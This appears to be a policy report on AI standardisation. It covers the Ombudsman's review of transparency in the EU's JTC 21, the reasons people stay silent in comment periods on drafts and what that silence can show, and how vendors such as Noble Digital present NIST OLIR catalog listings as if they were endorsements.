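On 12 May 2025, CEO asked the Commission, under the EU's law on access to documents, for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on quality and risk management. The responsible department replied on 28 August that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations.

The Commission does not regard itself as holding the minutes, which are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform. By its own account, though, five officials from one of its units can log in to JTC 21's folders there, so they can read the minutes. It had a better argument on affiliations, because the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

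CEO complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July without waiting for the answer. It argued that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, the Commission must make sure their drafting is open and balanced. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the working papers, and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. She pressed hardest on the Commission's statement, in a letter to CEO, that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produce them. The Court of Justice had said in *James Elliott* (2016)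 that the Commission must subject this work to "detailed monitoring".

The Commission replied in February 2026 that CEO had quoted the sentence incompletely, and accepted that the Commission has a central role before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials were on JTC 21's register as observers. But it maintained that CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the technical content. It also rejected applying the rules for its expert groups, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

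That is a strong objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but it doesn't apply to publishing affiliations, since a Microsoft employee can take part and still be listed as a Microsoft employee. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

By spring the case had narrowed to transparency. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, asked for a meeting with the Commission, mainly to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies. The Commission reads the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling as not covering papers from the drafting process, but Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on those papers.

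The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and she made several suggestions. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced the outcome under a headline about the request for transparency, so both defenders and critics of JTC 21 can cite it.

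The Ombudsman's decision concerns how well the Commission supervised CEN and CENELEC, because the Ombudsman examines EU institutions and the two standards bodies are private organisations. It is not a ruling that JTC 21 is balanced. Anjinho may have seen more than the public has, because the Commission passed on documents and information from the standards bodies, but the summary gives no breakdown of members.

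Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for the think tank OpenForum Europe, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the present law on European standardisation. The European Parliament and the member states could use the new regulation to require the publication of affiliations, which the Ombudsman can only suggest.

### SC 42

Even less information is public about SC 42. ISO's website lists the national bodies in each committee as participating members or observers, so anyone can see which countries have not joined. But sorting that list by region would be a poor measure of who takes part, because a member that abstains on every draft is still listed as participating. Ballot results would be more informative, but they normally circulate only within the committee. Nobody seems to have published a study of how often SC 42 members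 abstain or why some countries have not joined.

The public sees only the outcome. ETUC's December 2025 newsletter reported that two amendments on generative AI and two committee drafts, one of them on the use of AI to nudge people's behaviour, had been "approved with comments". It didn't say how many votes, comments or abstentions there were. In the invented ballot described earlier, 12 of 32 members were enough to pass a draft while 16 abstained, and "approved with comments" could describe that ballot or a nearly unanimous one.

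Civil society also sees less of SC 42's work than of JTC 21's. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend SC 42's plenary meeting in Sydney in October 2025, so they worked from the meeting documents. Other campaigners may have attended in national delegations. When CEO told the Commission that small firms, academics and civil society have less representation at ISO level, the Commission did not dispute it. It answered that Europe would accept international standards only if they fitted the AI Act, and that European experts had played a strong part in writing some of these standards.

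The Commission has already applied that safeguard once, when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a route to compliance with the Act's quality-management rules. But CEN and CENELEC can also adopt a standard in Europe without the Commission's citation. In November 2025 they put ISO/IEC 42001 to enquiry for direct adoption, so European commenters were in effect deciding whether to accept SC 42's text, with little chance of rewriting it. ANEC submitted comments just over two years after ISO published the standard.

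## Why people do not comment and what can be inferred from it

Someone may send no comment on a draft because they agree with it, or for at least six other reasons. The comment file looks the same in every case, so most of the evidence for telling these reasons apart is outside it.

| Reason for silence | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The group knew the draft, comments on other drafts from the same body, and adopts the final text without complaint |
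| Indifference | The group knew the draft and could have replied cheaply, and does nothing about the subject anywhere else |
| Not knowing | Nobody in the group's usual newsletters or trade press covered the draft, and replies start once somebody does |
| Cost | Replies come mostly from organisations with paid staff, and smaller ones reply when they get more time or a free copy |
| Belief that comments change nothing | Former commenters stop writing after the body leaves earlier texts as they were |
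| Influence already used | The silent organisation appears in meeting logs, workshop lists or committee registers from before the draft |
| Plan to object later | The same organisation raises its objection afterwards in court, in a legislature or in contract talks |

Several of these can apply at once. A small charity may be short of staff and also convinced that nobody would read its letter.

People who like a draft have less reason to comment than people who dislike it, which is the main argument for reading silence as agreement. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro (2013) examined 708 issues that commenters had raised on 12 major US rules and found that only 48 expressed support. Campaigns can change this pattern. Judge-Lord reports in *Public Pressure* that most commenters supported draft rules under the Obama administration and opposed them under Trump, because of the politics of the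 groups that mobilised them. If such a group says nothing about a draft, it has passed up a chance to praise it as well as to attack it.

### Shared objections that nobody sends

Everyone in a group can dislike a draft without anyone writing in. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A better rule benefits every member of the group, including those who did nothing to get it. One member's effort hardly changes the result, and that member alone bears the burden of it. So a rational, self-interested person leaves the work to others, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody does it. Olson held that this happens even when the whole group agrees on what it wants and how to get it.

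As a hypothetical example, suppose 100,000 job applicants would each gain 20 euros from a stricter bias test in a standard for hiring software. Suppose also that a decent comment takes 300 euros' worth of time to write and raises the chance of the stricter test by one percentage point. The comment is then worth 20,000 euros to the applicants together, but only 20 cents to the applicant who writes it.

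Small groups can escape the free-rider problem, because one member may have enough at stake to act alone. Olson thought that even small groups would do too little, and that their biggest members would contribute more than their share. A small software firm may therefore say nothing about a NIST draft because it expects Microsoft to comment. Its silence serves its interests only if Microsoft wants the same outcome.

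Large groups need coercion or a separate benefit that only members get in order to organise. Olson argued that big lobbying organisations get their strength as a by-product of the other things they do for members. This fits the US workplace rules, where unions that already existed for other reasons commented on most proposals. Olson's last chapter ends with the "forgotten groups" that have no organisation at all, such as migrant farm workers and consumers. People whom an AI system sorts or scores are much like these groups, since they are numerous and scattered and have seldom met.

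Olson also noticed that people will act for a cause if doing so takes almost no effort or money. He quoted Samuel Johnson, who said that the English of his day would have voted to restore the exiled Stuart kings but would not have given twenty shillings to do it. Signing a campaign's form letter takes little effort, like the vote, while reading a draft standard on risk management closely enough to criticise it is a larger sacrifice, more like the twenty shillings. This probably explains why a few US dockets receive millions of letters while most receive very few. Olson warned that the theory fits economic interests best and is of little use for charities or people devoted to lost causes, so it explains the silence of a bank's customers better than that of a civil rights group.

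Unhappy people may also simply leave. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how firms and other organisations decline, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". He later recalled that the book had treated exit as generally costless, unless loyalty holds people back, and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. Where leaving is easy, then, complaints can be rare even among very dissatisfied people.

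A company that dislikes a voluntary framework can decline to use it, so it may stay silent during the comment period and then not adopt the framework. Exit is harder with a harmonised European standard, because a company that ignores one has to prove compliance another way. Hirschman's reasoning suggests that those drafts would draw more comments than NIST's, but no published totals for the European enquiries allow a comparison. A job applicant usually has no such alternative, because refusing the employer's software tends to mean giving up the job.

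Hirschman later added that the effort of exercising voice can itself become a benefit. Some people value taking part in a public cause for its own sake, which would help explain why individuals sometimes comment on drafts even when, by Olson's reasoning, they have no motive to.

On a third account, asking people what they think may not settle the matter. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), the political sociologist John Gaventa asked why people in a poor Appalachian mining valley seemed to put up with outside companies controlling the land. Drawing on Steven Lukes's three dimensions of power, he argued that elites won the open decisions, then kept awkward issues off the agenda, and in time instilled a sense of powerlessness and acceptance (restated in Gaventa 2020, *Beyond the Prepositions*). At that last stage, people may sincerely say that they accept an arrangement that harms them.

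The political scientist James Scott objected that Gaventa had overlooked resistance that people hid from researchers and elites. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited* (2018), Gaventa called this one of the most useful critiques of his book, and described local groups that had fought destructive mining and unequal taxation while the valley looked passive in national politics. Two of the largest grew out of activists' research into who owned the land. If people speak up soon after they get information and an organisation, their earlier silence probably did not mean they agreed.

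The point about agendas applies to comment periods on AI standards better than the fear of eviction in a company-owned valley does, since nobody loses a home for writing to DIN. A draft on managing the risks of hiring software invites comments on how to manage them, so a person who thinks employers should not use such software at all has no obvious clause to comment on.

### Whether comments change the final text

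Many people seem to think that commenting on rules is difficult or futile, and do not comment even when they care about the result, according to the announcement of *The Whys and Hows of Commenting on Rules*, a Federalist Society event for potential commenters. A guest on Federal News Network, which covers the US government, said that companies that will have to pay for a rule are willing to comment, while the people it would protect often lack the resources.

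Some experts share this pessimism. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, wrote in 1992 that notice and comment is to public participation what Japanese Kabuki theatre is to human passions, a stylised display of something that really happens elsewhere. The law review article *Good Cause for Goodness’ Sake* opens with this comparison. If Elliott is right, silence is a sensible response to a ritual and reveals nothing about what people think of the draft.

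Shapiro's study tests this on 12 final rules issued from 2008 to 2011, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million in a year. People were watching these rules, which drew an average of 1,126 comments. Research assistants read the explanations that agencies published with the rules and recorded, for each issue, what the commenters wanted and whether the agency agreed.

| Type of request | Agency agreed |
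|---|---|
| Clarify the text | 54% |
| Make the rule less strict | 41% |
| Make the rule stricter | 35% |
| Any change with an economic argument | 29% |
| Any change based on an objection to the agency's legal authority | 14% |

Agencies agreed with commenters on 42 percent of the issues. In about one in eleven of those cases they left the text alone, for example because they thought it already met the concern, so roughly 38 percent of issues led to a change. Commenting was therefore far from mere theater. Shapiro also found that agencies were no more likely to agree when several commenters raised an issue than when only one did. A lone commenter on a major US rule therefore has a fair chance of influencing it, provided the comment makes a usable point.

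There are reasons to discount these figures a little. The assistants worked from the agencies' own summaries, so they would have missed any comment that an agency overlooked. Shapiro also left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each because they would have taken too long to process. And agencies may propose more than they want so that they can look responsive when they scale back, in which case some of the changes would have happened anyway.

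The low figure for legal objections rests on only 42 issues, and Shapiro doubts that the commenters who raised them expected to win at that stage. They were probably preparing to sue. An agency that accepted such an objection might withdraw the whole proposal, and the sample could not include withdrawn rules. These comments at least gave some sign of a planned challenge, but issue exhaustion does not apply to NIST's voluntary guidance, so a company that plans to fight it later can wait without commenting.

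Earlier research on less prominent rules is mixed. In Shapiro's summary, William West found significant changes in 16 of 42 rules and could not be sure that comments had caused even those, while Susan Webb Yackee concluded from 40 rules that interest groups' comments often do affect the result. Amy McKay and Yackee found that when both sides of a dispute comment, the side that sends more comments tends to get its way. One side's silence can therefore affect the final rule even when the agency takes comments into account.

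A newer approach compares the text of proposed and final rules. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (2026), used software to extract each sentence in US rules that states what someone must, must not or may do, then matched 954 proposed rules from the past decade with their final versions. Only 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and about 2,050 survived with modified wording. The final rules also contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the proposal.

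If those 13,700 are the missing 68 percent, about 6,400 obligations survived, and roughly half of the obligations in the final rules were new. Someone who read a proposal and had no objection had agreed, at most, to the half that survived from it. The true share of new obligations must be lower, because the software tracks wording and counts a heavily rewritten requirement as one obligation dropped and another added.

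Leahey's figures do not show that comments caused the changes. Treasury rules kept 57 percent of their proposed obligations and Interior Department rules only 19 percent, but comments are just one of several possible reasons for the gap. Fan and Yao found that the EPA mostly revised obligations that nobody had commented on. Leahey suggests that companies and public interest groups may be spending effort on provisions that were never likely to become law. Similarly, people who dislike a clause may stay silent because such clauses are so often removed.

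An unchanged text does not prove that comments were useless. In the *Conclusion* to Judge-Lord's study, rules whose proposals already addressed environmental justice were less likely to change when they drew more comments. The agencies had probably expected the scrutiny and prepared for it.

There seems to be no study of why people do not comment on AI standards. For the first editions of the AI Act standards, people have good reason to doubt that commenting will make a difference, because comments from the enquiry may be held until the next version. A national expert who skipped those enquiries for that reason understood the rules correctly.

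### When silence amounts to consent

Even a person with no objection has not necessarily consented. Philosophers have argued about the difference for centuries, mostly over whether people who never explicitly agreed to obey a government have tacitly consented to do so.

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to its laws for as long as they do so. Locke inferred this consent from what people do. Those who borrow the idea tend to forget that the consent ends when the person gives up the land or leaves, and that it never makes anyone a full member of the society, which takes an express promise. The closest equivalent to Locke's traveller in AI standards is a company that sells its product under an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It has accepted the standard by using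 it, whether or not it commented on the draft.

David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) argues that implied consent exists only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". Hume gives the example of a poor worker who speaks no foreign language, lives from day to day, and so cannot really choose to leave the country. Saying that this worker consents by staying, he argues, is like saying that a passenger who was carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who knew a country's government and laws before settling there.

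Most modern philosophers side with Hume about governments but accept that silence can be consent in smaller settings. A. John Simmons describes a company chairman who tells the board that next week's meeting will move to Tuesday at eight and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed. Meetings often run this way. In a sample script for faculty meetings at Hampden-Sydney College in Virginia, the chair says "Without objection", pauses, and declares the motion adopted.

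Simmons set out conditions for silence to count as consent. People must know that their silence will be taken as consent, have a reasonable period in which to object, and know when that period ends. Objecting must also be fairly easy and must not harm the objector too much. *Tacit Consent, Individual Will and Political Obligation*, from IAPSS, a political science students' association, uses these conditions to question whether citizens consent to the state.

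The strongest case for treating silence in a comment period like silence in a boardroom is that people had a fair chance to object. The standards body published the draft and announced the dates, and an objection needed only an email. The people affected belong to organisations that watch for such drafts and object loudly when something bothers them. If none of them wrote, the most likely explanation is that none of them minded. A standards body also cannot wait for everybody, and somebody who ignored a fair invitation has a weaker complaint than somebody who never had one.

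Two philosophers offer some support for treating silence as consent. In *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) defends tacit consent as a part of legitimacy by defining it as the absence of active dissent, whereas Locke relied on residence. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption, which evidence can overturn, that someone has actually consented.

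The argument holds up well for the routine questions that SC 42 circulates to its members. As in a boardroom, members know that silence counts as agreement, and they get longer notice than a board would.

The inference from silence to consent holds up partly for large AI developers facing a NIST draft. They follow NIST's work, commenting by email is free, and many of them file comments. Their silence is most informative when they comment on some parts of a draft and not others. If a company sends ten pages on a draft and criticises two clauses, it has probably accepted the others, or at least does not mind them much. But NIST does not tell readers in its requests for comments that it will count a missing reply as approval, so Simmons's first condition fails. Any acceptance also covered only voluntary advice, not the legal role that Texas later gave to the Generative AI Profile.

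The argument fails at nearly every step for the people on whom companies use these systems, who are closer to Hume's sleeping passenger than to the settler who read the laws first. A notice in the Federal Register or on a national standards body's website reaches very few of them. Objecting is easy only for someone who has already found the draft, understood it and worked out what it would change. Some are represented by organisations that follow standards, such as the equality bodies in JTC 21, but most are not.

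Under Davis's version, a standards body might still be able to presume that silence means agreement until evidence turns up against it. That requires a way for people to object after the comment period closes. NIST can revise its guidance at any time, which helps. But individuals have no formal way to object to a harmonised European standard, so a patient who first encounters one in a hospital cannot directly rebut the presumption.

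### How often objectors would all stay silent

Whether silence is evidence of agreement depends on how likely silence would be if people disagreed. The following calculation illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose 200 organisations object to a draft, and each has a 1 percent chance of sending a comment. The chance that none of them comments is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. If each has only a 0.1 percent chance of commenting, the chance that none does rises to about 82 percent. The number of objectors and the strength of their objections are the same in both cases.

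If nobody objects to a draft, the chance of receiving no objections is 100 percent. Someone who initially thinks that 200 objectors and none are equally likely, and then sees an empty file, should lower the chance of 200 objectors from 50 percent to about 12 percent in the first case above. In the second, they should lower it only to 45 percent, because the empty file is very weak evidence that nobody objects.

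| Invented case | Average number of comments | Chance of no comments |
|---|---|---|
| 200 objectors, each 1% likely to comment | 2 | 13% |
| 200 objectors, each 0.1% likely to comment | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10 objectors, each 50% likely to comment | 5 | 0.1% |
| 200 objectors; half the time none hears of the draft, otherwise each is 2% likely to comment | 2 | 51% |

If ten large AI developers with staff who follow NIST all disliked a draft, complete silence from them would be very surprising. Their silence is therefore good evidence that they did not all dislike it, or that they had already settled the matter in some other way. Silence from 200 small charities would be poor evidence of their views. Interpreting silence requires knowing who might have objected and how often such people comment on similar drafts.

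The first three cases also assume that organisations decide independently. In practice, they read the same newsletters and miss the same notices. In the fourth case, where decisions are linked, the average number of comments is two, as in the first, but the chance of silence is about 51 percent, nearly four times as high. Such dependence is likely wherever one announcement or campaign determines whether a whole group hears of a draft, and it makes silence weaker evidence than the simple formula suggests.

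Organisations can also depend on each other in a way that makes silence less likely. If all 200 belong to one trade association and leave the comment to its staff, they count as one organisation in the calculation. If the association would object nine times out of ten, the chance of silence is 10 percent, however many members it has.

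## How catalog listings and quiet reviews are presented as approval

A vendor can use a public review as a selling point even if hardly anyone took part in it. Outsiders write many of the mappings in NIST's OLIR Catalog, and each new mapping goes through a 30-day public review. In April 2026, a company announced that NIST's catalog now included its AI governance product, in wording that a hurried buyer could mistake for approval.

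A mapping pairs items in a NIST document with related items elsewhere. For example, NIST hosts one between the AI RMF and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs Govern 1.6, the AI RMF item that calls for an inventory of AI systems, with five ISO entries on resources: documentation, data, tooling, computing and people. A company that already has the ISO paperwork can see which records might help with the inventory. It would still have to check whether those records list its AI systems, because related items can cover different things.

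### The eight steps of a submission

*National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Barrett, Keller and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules for submitting a mapping. These rules still apply, according to NIST's *Online Informative References Submissions* (2020), last updated on 9 November 2026. An individual, team or organisation may submit a mapping, and NIST calls the submitter a developer. Developers often own the document or product they compare with NIST's, but outside experts can submit mappings too.

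| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Account | Developer | Emails NIST to ask for an account and encloses a signed participation agreement |
| 2. Development | Developer | Downloads NIST's template and fills in the mapping |
| 3. Submission | Developer | Enters the mapping in NIST's online tool and checks it against the specification |
| 4. Posting | Developer | Puts the mapping on a public website and sends it to NIST for screening |
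| 5. Screening | NIST | Checks that the submission is complete, accurate and well-formed |
| 6. Public review | NIST, the public, developer | NIST adds an entry to the catalog and takes comments for 30 days, then gives the developer 30 days to respond |
| 7. Final listing | NIST | Changes the entry's status to "final" and announces it |
| 8. Maintenance | Developer and NIST | The developer updates the mapping when necessary, and either side can archive it |

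The entry appears in the catalog when the review starts, before the public has had a formal chance to comment, so a company can truthfully announce on the first day that NIST's catalog lists its mapping. Until the review ends, the entry is labelled a work-in-progress draft, a preliminary draft or a draft. NIST advises organisations not to implement work-in-progress drafts.

NIST sets no minimum number of comments. After the review of a complete draft, NIST and the developer decide whether the mapping is ready. A quiet review is probably the quickest route to a final listing, because the developer has no comments to answer. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024), a companion guide for users, uses "final" to mean that someone has addressed the comments from the review, which is trivially true if there were none.

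A quiet review also makes outside scrutiny less likely. Barrett and colleagues give two examples of when NIST might consult independent experts, and both start with somebody raising a problem. NIST may lack the expertise to judge whether the developer has dealt with the comments, or it may disagree with how the developer proposes to resolve an issue.

Few people have a reason to object. Reviewing a vendor's mapping requires knowing the NIST document well and reading a long spreadsheet about a product the reviewer may never buy. Competitors know enough to do it but may prefer to spend the time on their own mapping. As in the earlier calculation, silence is weak evidence of agreement when each possible objector is so unlikely to write.

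An outsider usually can't tell whether a review was quiet. Reviewers email their comments to NIST, and the participation agreement says only that the comments and the developer's replies may become public. Each catalog entry has a details page with fields such as status, version and posting date, but none for the number of public comments. Its "Comments" field holds the developer's own notes, and Barrett and colleagues give "None" as the sample entry for this field. Someone who saw that on a real entry could easily conclude that the public review had drawn no response.

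In principle, review continues after the final listing. Anyone can send comments at any time, and NIST forwards them to the developer. A major revision goes through the whole process again, a minor one gets another 30-day comment period, and an administrative change needs no comment period.

### What NIST vouches for

When NIST screens a vendor's product mapping for "accuracy," it doesn't check whether the mapping is right. NIST calls a mapping bilateral if it owns the document on the other side of the comparison and either wrote or validated the mapping. A mapping is unilateral if a third party mapped something that NIST does not own, and NIST has not validated the developer's assertions. Mappings of commercial products are therefore always unilateral. The accuracy check probably covers things like correct identifiers and version numbers, though NIST doesn't spell this out.

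NIST says in several places that a listing is not an endorsement. According to its *Informative Reference Catalog*, identifying a commercial entity there does not imply that NIST recommends it. In its FAQ, NIST adds that the references come with "no guarantees or endorsements" and that users must check them themselves before relying on them. According to the user guide, a mapping also does not certify an organisation's compliance.

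NIST also advises federal civilian agencies to look first for its own mappings, then for those from other agencies, and to use third-party mappings, such as a vendor's, only if the government has written none.

Some of NIST's other wording is much easier to misuse, because a marketing department could quote it word for word and still mislead customers. In its guide for users, NIST describes all OLIR mappings as "authoritative". In its FAQ, it uses the word only for a mapping made by the organisation that wrote the document being mapped to NIST's. By that definition, every vendor that maps its own product produces an authoritative mapping. NIST also says it has validated all the data in the catalog, but this means only that it checked the data against the submission requirements.

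### BXAI-OS

Noble Digital, an advisory firm, sells BXAI-OS, which it describes as an operating system for governing a company's AI agents. The product turns policies into rules that software can apply. On 27 April 2026 the firm issued a press release, ACCESS Newswire's *AI Governance Architecture Listed in NIST Catalog* (2026), which gives the catalog numbers as 202 and 203. The firm names the AI RMF and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as examples of what the catalog's mappings cover, so there is presumably one entry for each.

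| Noble Digital's statement | Comparison with NIST's guidance |
|---|---|
| BXAI-OS is "officially cataloged" | Fits any entry, including a draft that is still under review |
| It is a "NIST Informative Reference" | NIST uses the term for the mapping, not the product, and outsiders write many of them |
| The mapping is "federally screened" | NIST screens every submission, but it does not validate a vendor's assertions |
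| The mapping "demonstrates" how the product "aligns with and operationalizes" NIST frameworks | The mapping records the developer's own judgement |
| It is the first "design thinking framework" in the catalog | NIST sorts submitters into public sector, private sector, academia and other, so its categories can't confirm this |

None of these statements is plainly false, although the fourth overstates what a mapping can show. Noble Digital never wrote that NIST had endorsed or approved the product. But the firm misleadingly described the screening without its limits, and it didn't mention that a listing is not an endorsement or that the public gets 30 days to comment.

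The listing also appears next to unrelated claims. Noble Digital writes that the product's rules "ensure AI agents do not hallucinate, go rogue, or contradict company policy", but nothing in the OLIR process tests this. NIST checks a spreadsheet about the product and never runs the product. A reader who sees "federally screened" a few paragraphs later may well assume that NIST tested it.

The firm also tied the listing to Colorado's earlier AI law, whose repeal the governor signed 17 days later. It said that aligning with NIST frameworks "can support a rebuttable presumption of compliance", but buying a mapped product would not have been enough to qualify for it.

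Noble Digital did not state whether entries 202 and 203 were drafts or final. The review and the developer's response period can together take 60 days, so entries that NIST posted after 26 February could still have been drafts when the release went out on 27 April. The entries' details pages show their current status, but their status that day is harder to recover because NIST removes the draft from the catalog once a mapping becomes final.

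NIST's announcements don't settle the question. Its cybersecurity news page, *News & Updates*, carried no notice about BXAI-OS between late June and early December 2026. But it didn't announce anyone else's mapping either, so the lack of a notice means very little. NIST also has a mailing list for OLIR announcements, and the entries could have become final before late June.

No comments on the two mappings seem to be public, but NIST may still have received some. Anyone could ask NIST or request the emails under the Freedom of Information Act.

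### Other submitters

P-SSCRM (2026), dated 20 February, is a much plainer announcement about the P-SSCRM framework for managing risks in software supply chains. It describes the OLIR programme in one sentence, then reports that the framework's mapping to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework "has been accepted as part of the OLIR program". It links to the mapping and to a spreadsheet version, but does not mention screening, legal deadlines or what customers might gain.

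P-SSCRM's mapping is a crosswalk, the simplest of the three mapping types that NIST accepts. A crosswalk records only that two items are related. The other two types also describe how, for example by marking one item as a subset of another or as support for it. The team labeled its mapping correctly, so a reader who knows the term would not expect too much from it.

Even this notice leaves the mapping's status unclear, because "accepted" is not one of NIST's labels and could mean either that the mapping had passed screening or that NIST had made it final. As with BXAI-OS, no public comments on the mapping seem to be available. The comparison is also a little unfair to Noble Digital, because it was looking for customers, while the P-SSCRM team was posting news for existing users of its framework.

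The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a free catalogue of security and privacy safeguards. *NIST OLIR Project SCF Participation*, a page on the organisation's test site, states that taking part is not an endorsement by NIST. But the same page promotes NIST's acceptance under the headings "Third-Party Validation" and "Regulatory Trust", and invites readers to download a "NIST-Recognized Controls Framework".

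The first heading is defensible if it refers only to the format of the mappings, which NIST checks. The second is harder to defend. Under it, SCF argues that taking part shows its mappings are "credible and recognized at the federal level", but NIST has not validated their content and tells federal agencies to prefer the government's own mappings.

NIST has accepted two of SCF's mappings, neither of which concerns AI. They compare the 2023 edition of SCF with versions of two NIST cybersecurity documents that NIST has since updated. SCF's mapping to the AI RMF, Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), dated 27 March, is not one of the two. Yet the page on OLIR participation lists the AI RMF among the NIST documents to which the programme connects SCF, so a buyer interested in AI could easily assume that NIST had accepted that mapping as well.

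### Claims of alignment without any review

A company can claim that its product fits an AI standard without a catalog entry. The security vendor Onyx states that its platform "aligns explicitly" to the four functions of the AI RMF (govern, map, measure and manage) and produces the expected records for each. Nexora (2026), which sells AI governance systems, lists seven names under "Aligned with", including the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Three of the seven are laws or legal disclosure rules, such as the EU AI Act, so a company can't choose whether to follow them as it can with a framework.

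"Aligned" has no fixed meaning in either case. It could describe a product that a team checked against every item in the standard, or one whose designers had read the standard and broadly agreed with it. A buyer can ask for stronger evidence with ISO/IEC 42001, because independent auditors certify organisations against it. That standard covers management, though, so a certificate doesn't show that a particular product is safe or accurate. NIST offers no equivalent certificate for the AI RMF.

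Some authors disclose much more. In *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, Saxton (2026) compares the AI RMF with his own set of controls for companies that adopt AI. Of the 72 items he lists, his controls meet 47 directly and 25 in part. He says he drafted the mapping with AI assistance on 9 November and reviewed it himself the next day, and he rates his confidence in each item (high for 62 and medium for 10). No outsider seems to have checked the result, but readers can see that and can dispute individual items, neither of which is possible with Nexora's list.

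Nobody seems to have counted how many vendors make claims like these, or what share of the claims are backed by any mapping, so these examples can't show whether Noble Digital's release was typical.

### The case for submitters

NIST encourages software vendors and service providers to submit mappings, so a vendor that submits one is using the catalog as intended. Mappings also save a lot of work. Without them, an analyst comparing two security documents may have to copy both into a spreadsheet and match them line by line, and another analyst will often reach different answers. With the catalog, users can compare several documents against one NIST text and focus on the doubtful matches.

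A listed mapping is also easier to check than ordinary marketing. The developer has to publish it, name a contact and keep it up to date. NIST identifies who submitted it and records a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that helps readers tell whether the public copy still matches the one NIST received. The developer also promises to answer NIST's questions about it within ten business days. Onyx and Nexora make no such commitments when they write "aligned".

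Companies may generally state facts about themselves, including that a catalog lists their work. If vendors could never mention their entries, they would have little reason to prepare them, and the catalog would lose useful mappings. This seems a good argument for allowing a sentence such as "NIST's catalog lists our mapping to the AI RMF as a draft", with a link. It is a weaker defence of "federally screened" on its own, because buyers learn that there was a check but not what it left out.

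### Rules on claims of endorsement

The most specific limits are in the participation agreement that every developer signs, which Barrett and colleagues reproduce. A developer may not use NIST's name or logo on any advertisement, product or service related to the agreement, and may not imply in any way that taking part is an endorsement of a product. Developers may advertise their participation only for the specific versions of mappings on the final list.

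A developer may struggle to follow all of these rules at once. The programme's full name begins with "NIST", so a company can hardly advertise its participation without using the name it must keep out of advertisements. NIST probably intends to let developers name the programme but not use NIST's name to promote a product. It could make this clearer by publishing an example of acceptable wording.

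If entries 202 and 203 were still drafts on 27 April, Noble Digital's release would be hard to reconcile with the rule about the final list, assuming that a press release counts as advertising. If they were final, the firm had permission to advertise its participation, and the remaining question is whether it implied an endorsement. "Federally screened" comes close to implying one for a reader who doesn't know what the screening covers. The P-SSCRM notice raises a similar question because its team did not give a status either, though it is far less like an advertisement.

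NIST's main sanction is to end a developer's participation. It must give ten business days' notice, and the developer has five business days to appeal with evidence. There seems to be no public record of NIST ending a developer's participation over advertising. This could mean that developers behave well, that NIST sorts out problems by email, or that nobody checks their press releases.

NIST has a longer history of protecting its name in measurement. A federal regulation (15 CFR 200.113) forbids customers of its calibration service to suggest that NIST approves or recommends their instruments, but lets a manufacturer state truthfully that NIST has calibrated the manufacturer's reference standards. The same approach would suit the OLIR Catalog. A vendor could report what NIST did without implying a conclusion that NIST never reached.

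US consumer-protection law applies whether or not a company has signed anything. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, and it judges them by their overall impression, so a literally true statement can still be deceptive. Since April 2024, a separate FTC rule has banned materially misrepresenting, even by implication, that a government body endorses a business, and the FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. It has used the rule mostly against outright scams, such as debt-relief companies that pretended to work with the Department of Education.

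The closest precedents concern Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, two data-transfer programmes run by NIST's parent, the Department of Commerce. The FTC settled dozens of cases with companies that falsely claimed to take part. Many had joined and let their certification lapse, but left the claim on their websites. A company that advertises a draft mapping as accepted, or an old mapping as current, makes a similar mistake.

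The FTC has also acted on claims that a product meets a technical standard. In January 2025 it announced a $1 million settlement with accessiBe, which had advertised that its AI tool could make any website comply with the main web accessibility guidelines. The FTC alleged that the tool could not do this. The guidelines contain requirements that can be tested on a web page, so the claim could be disproved.

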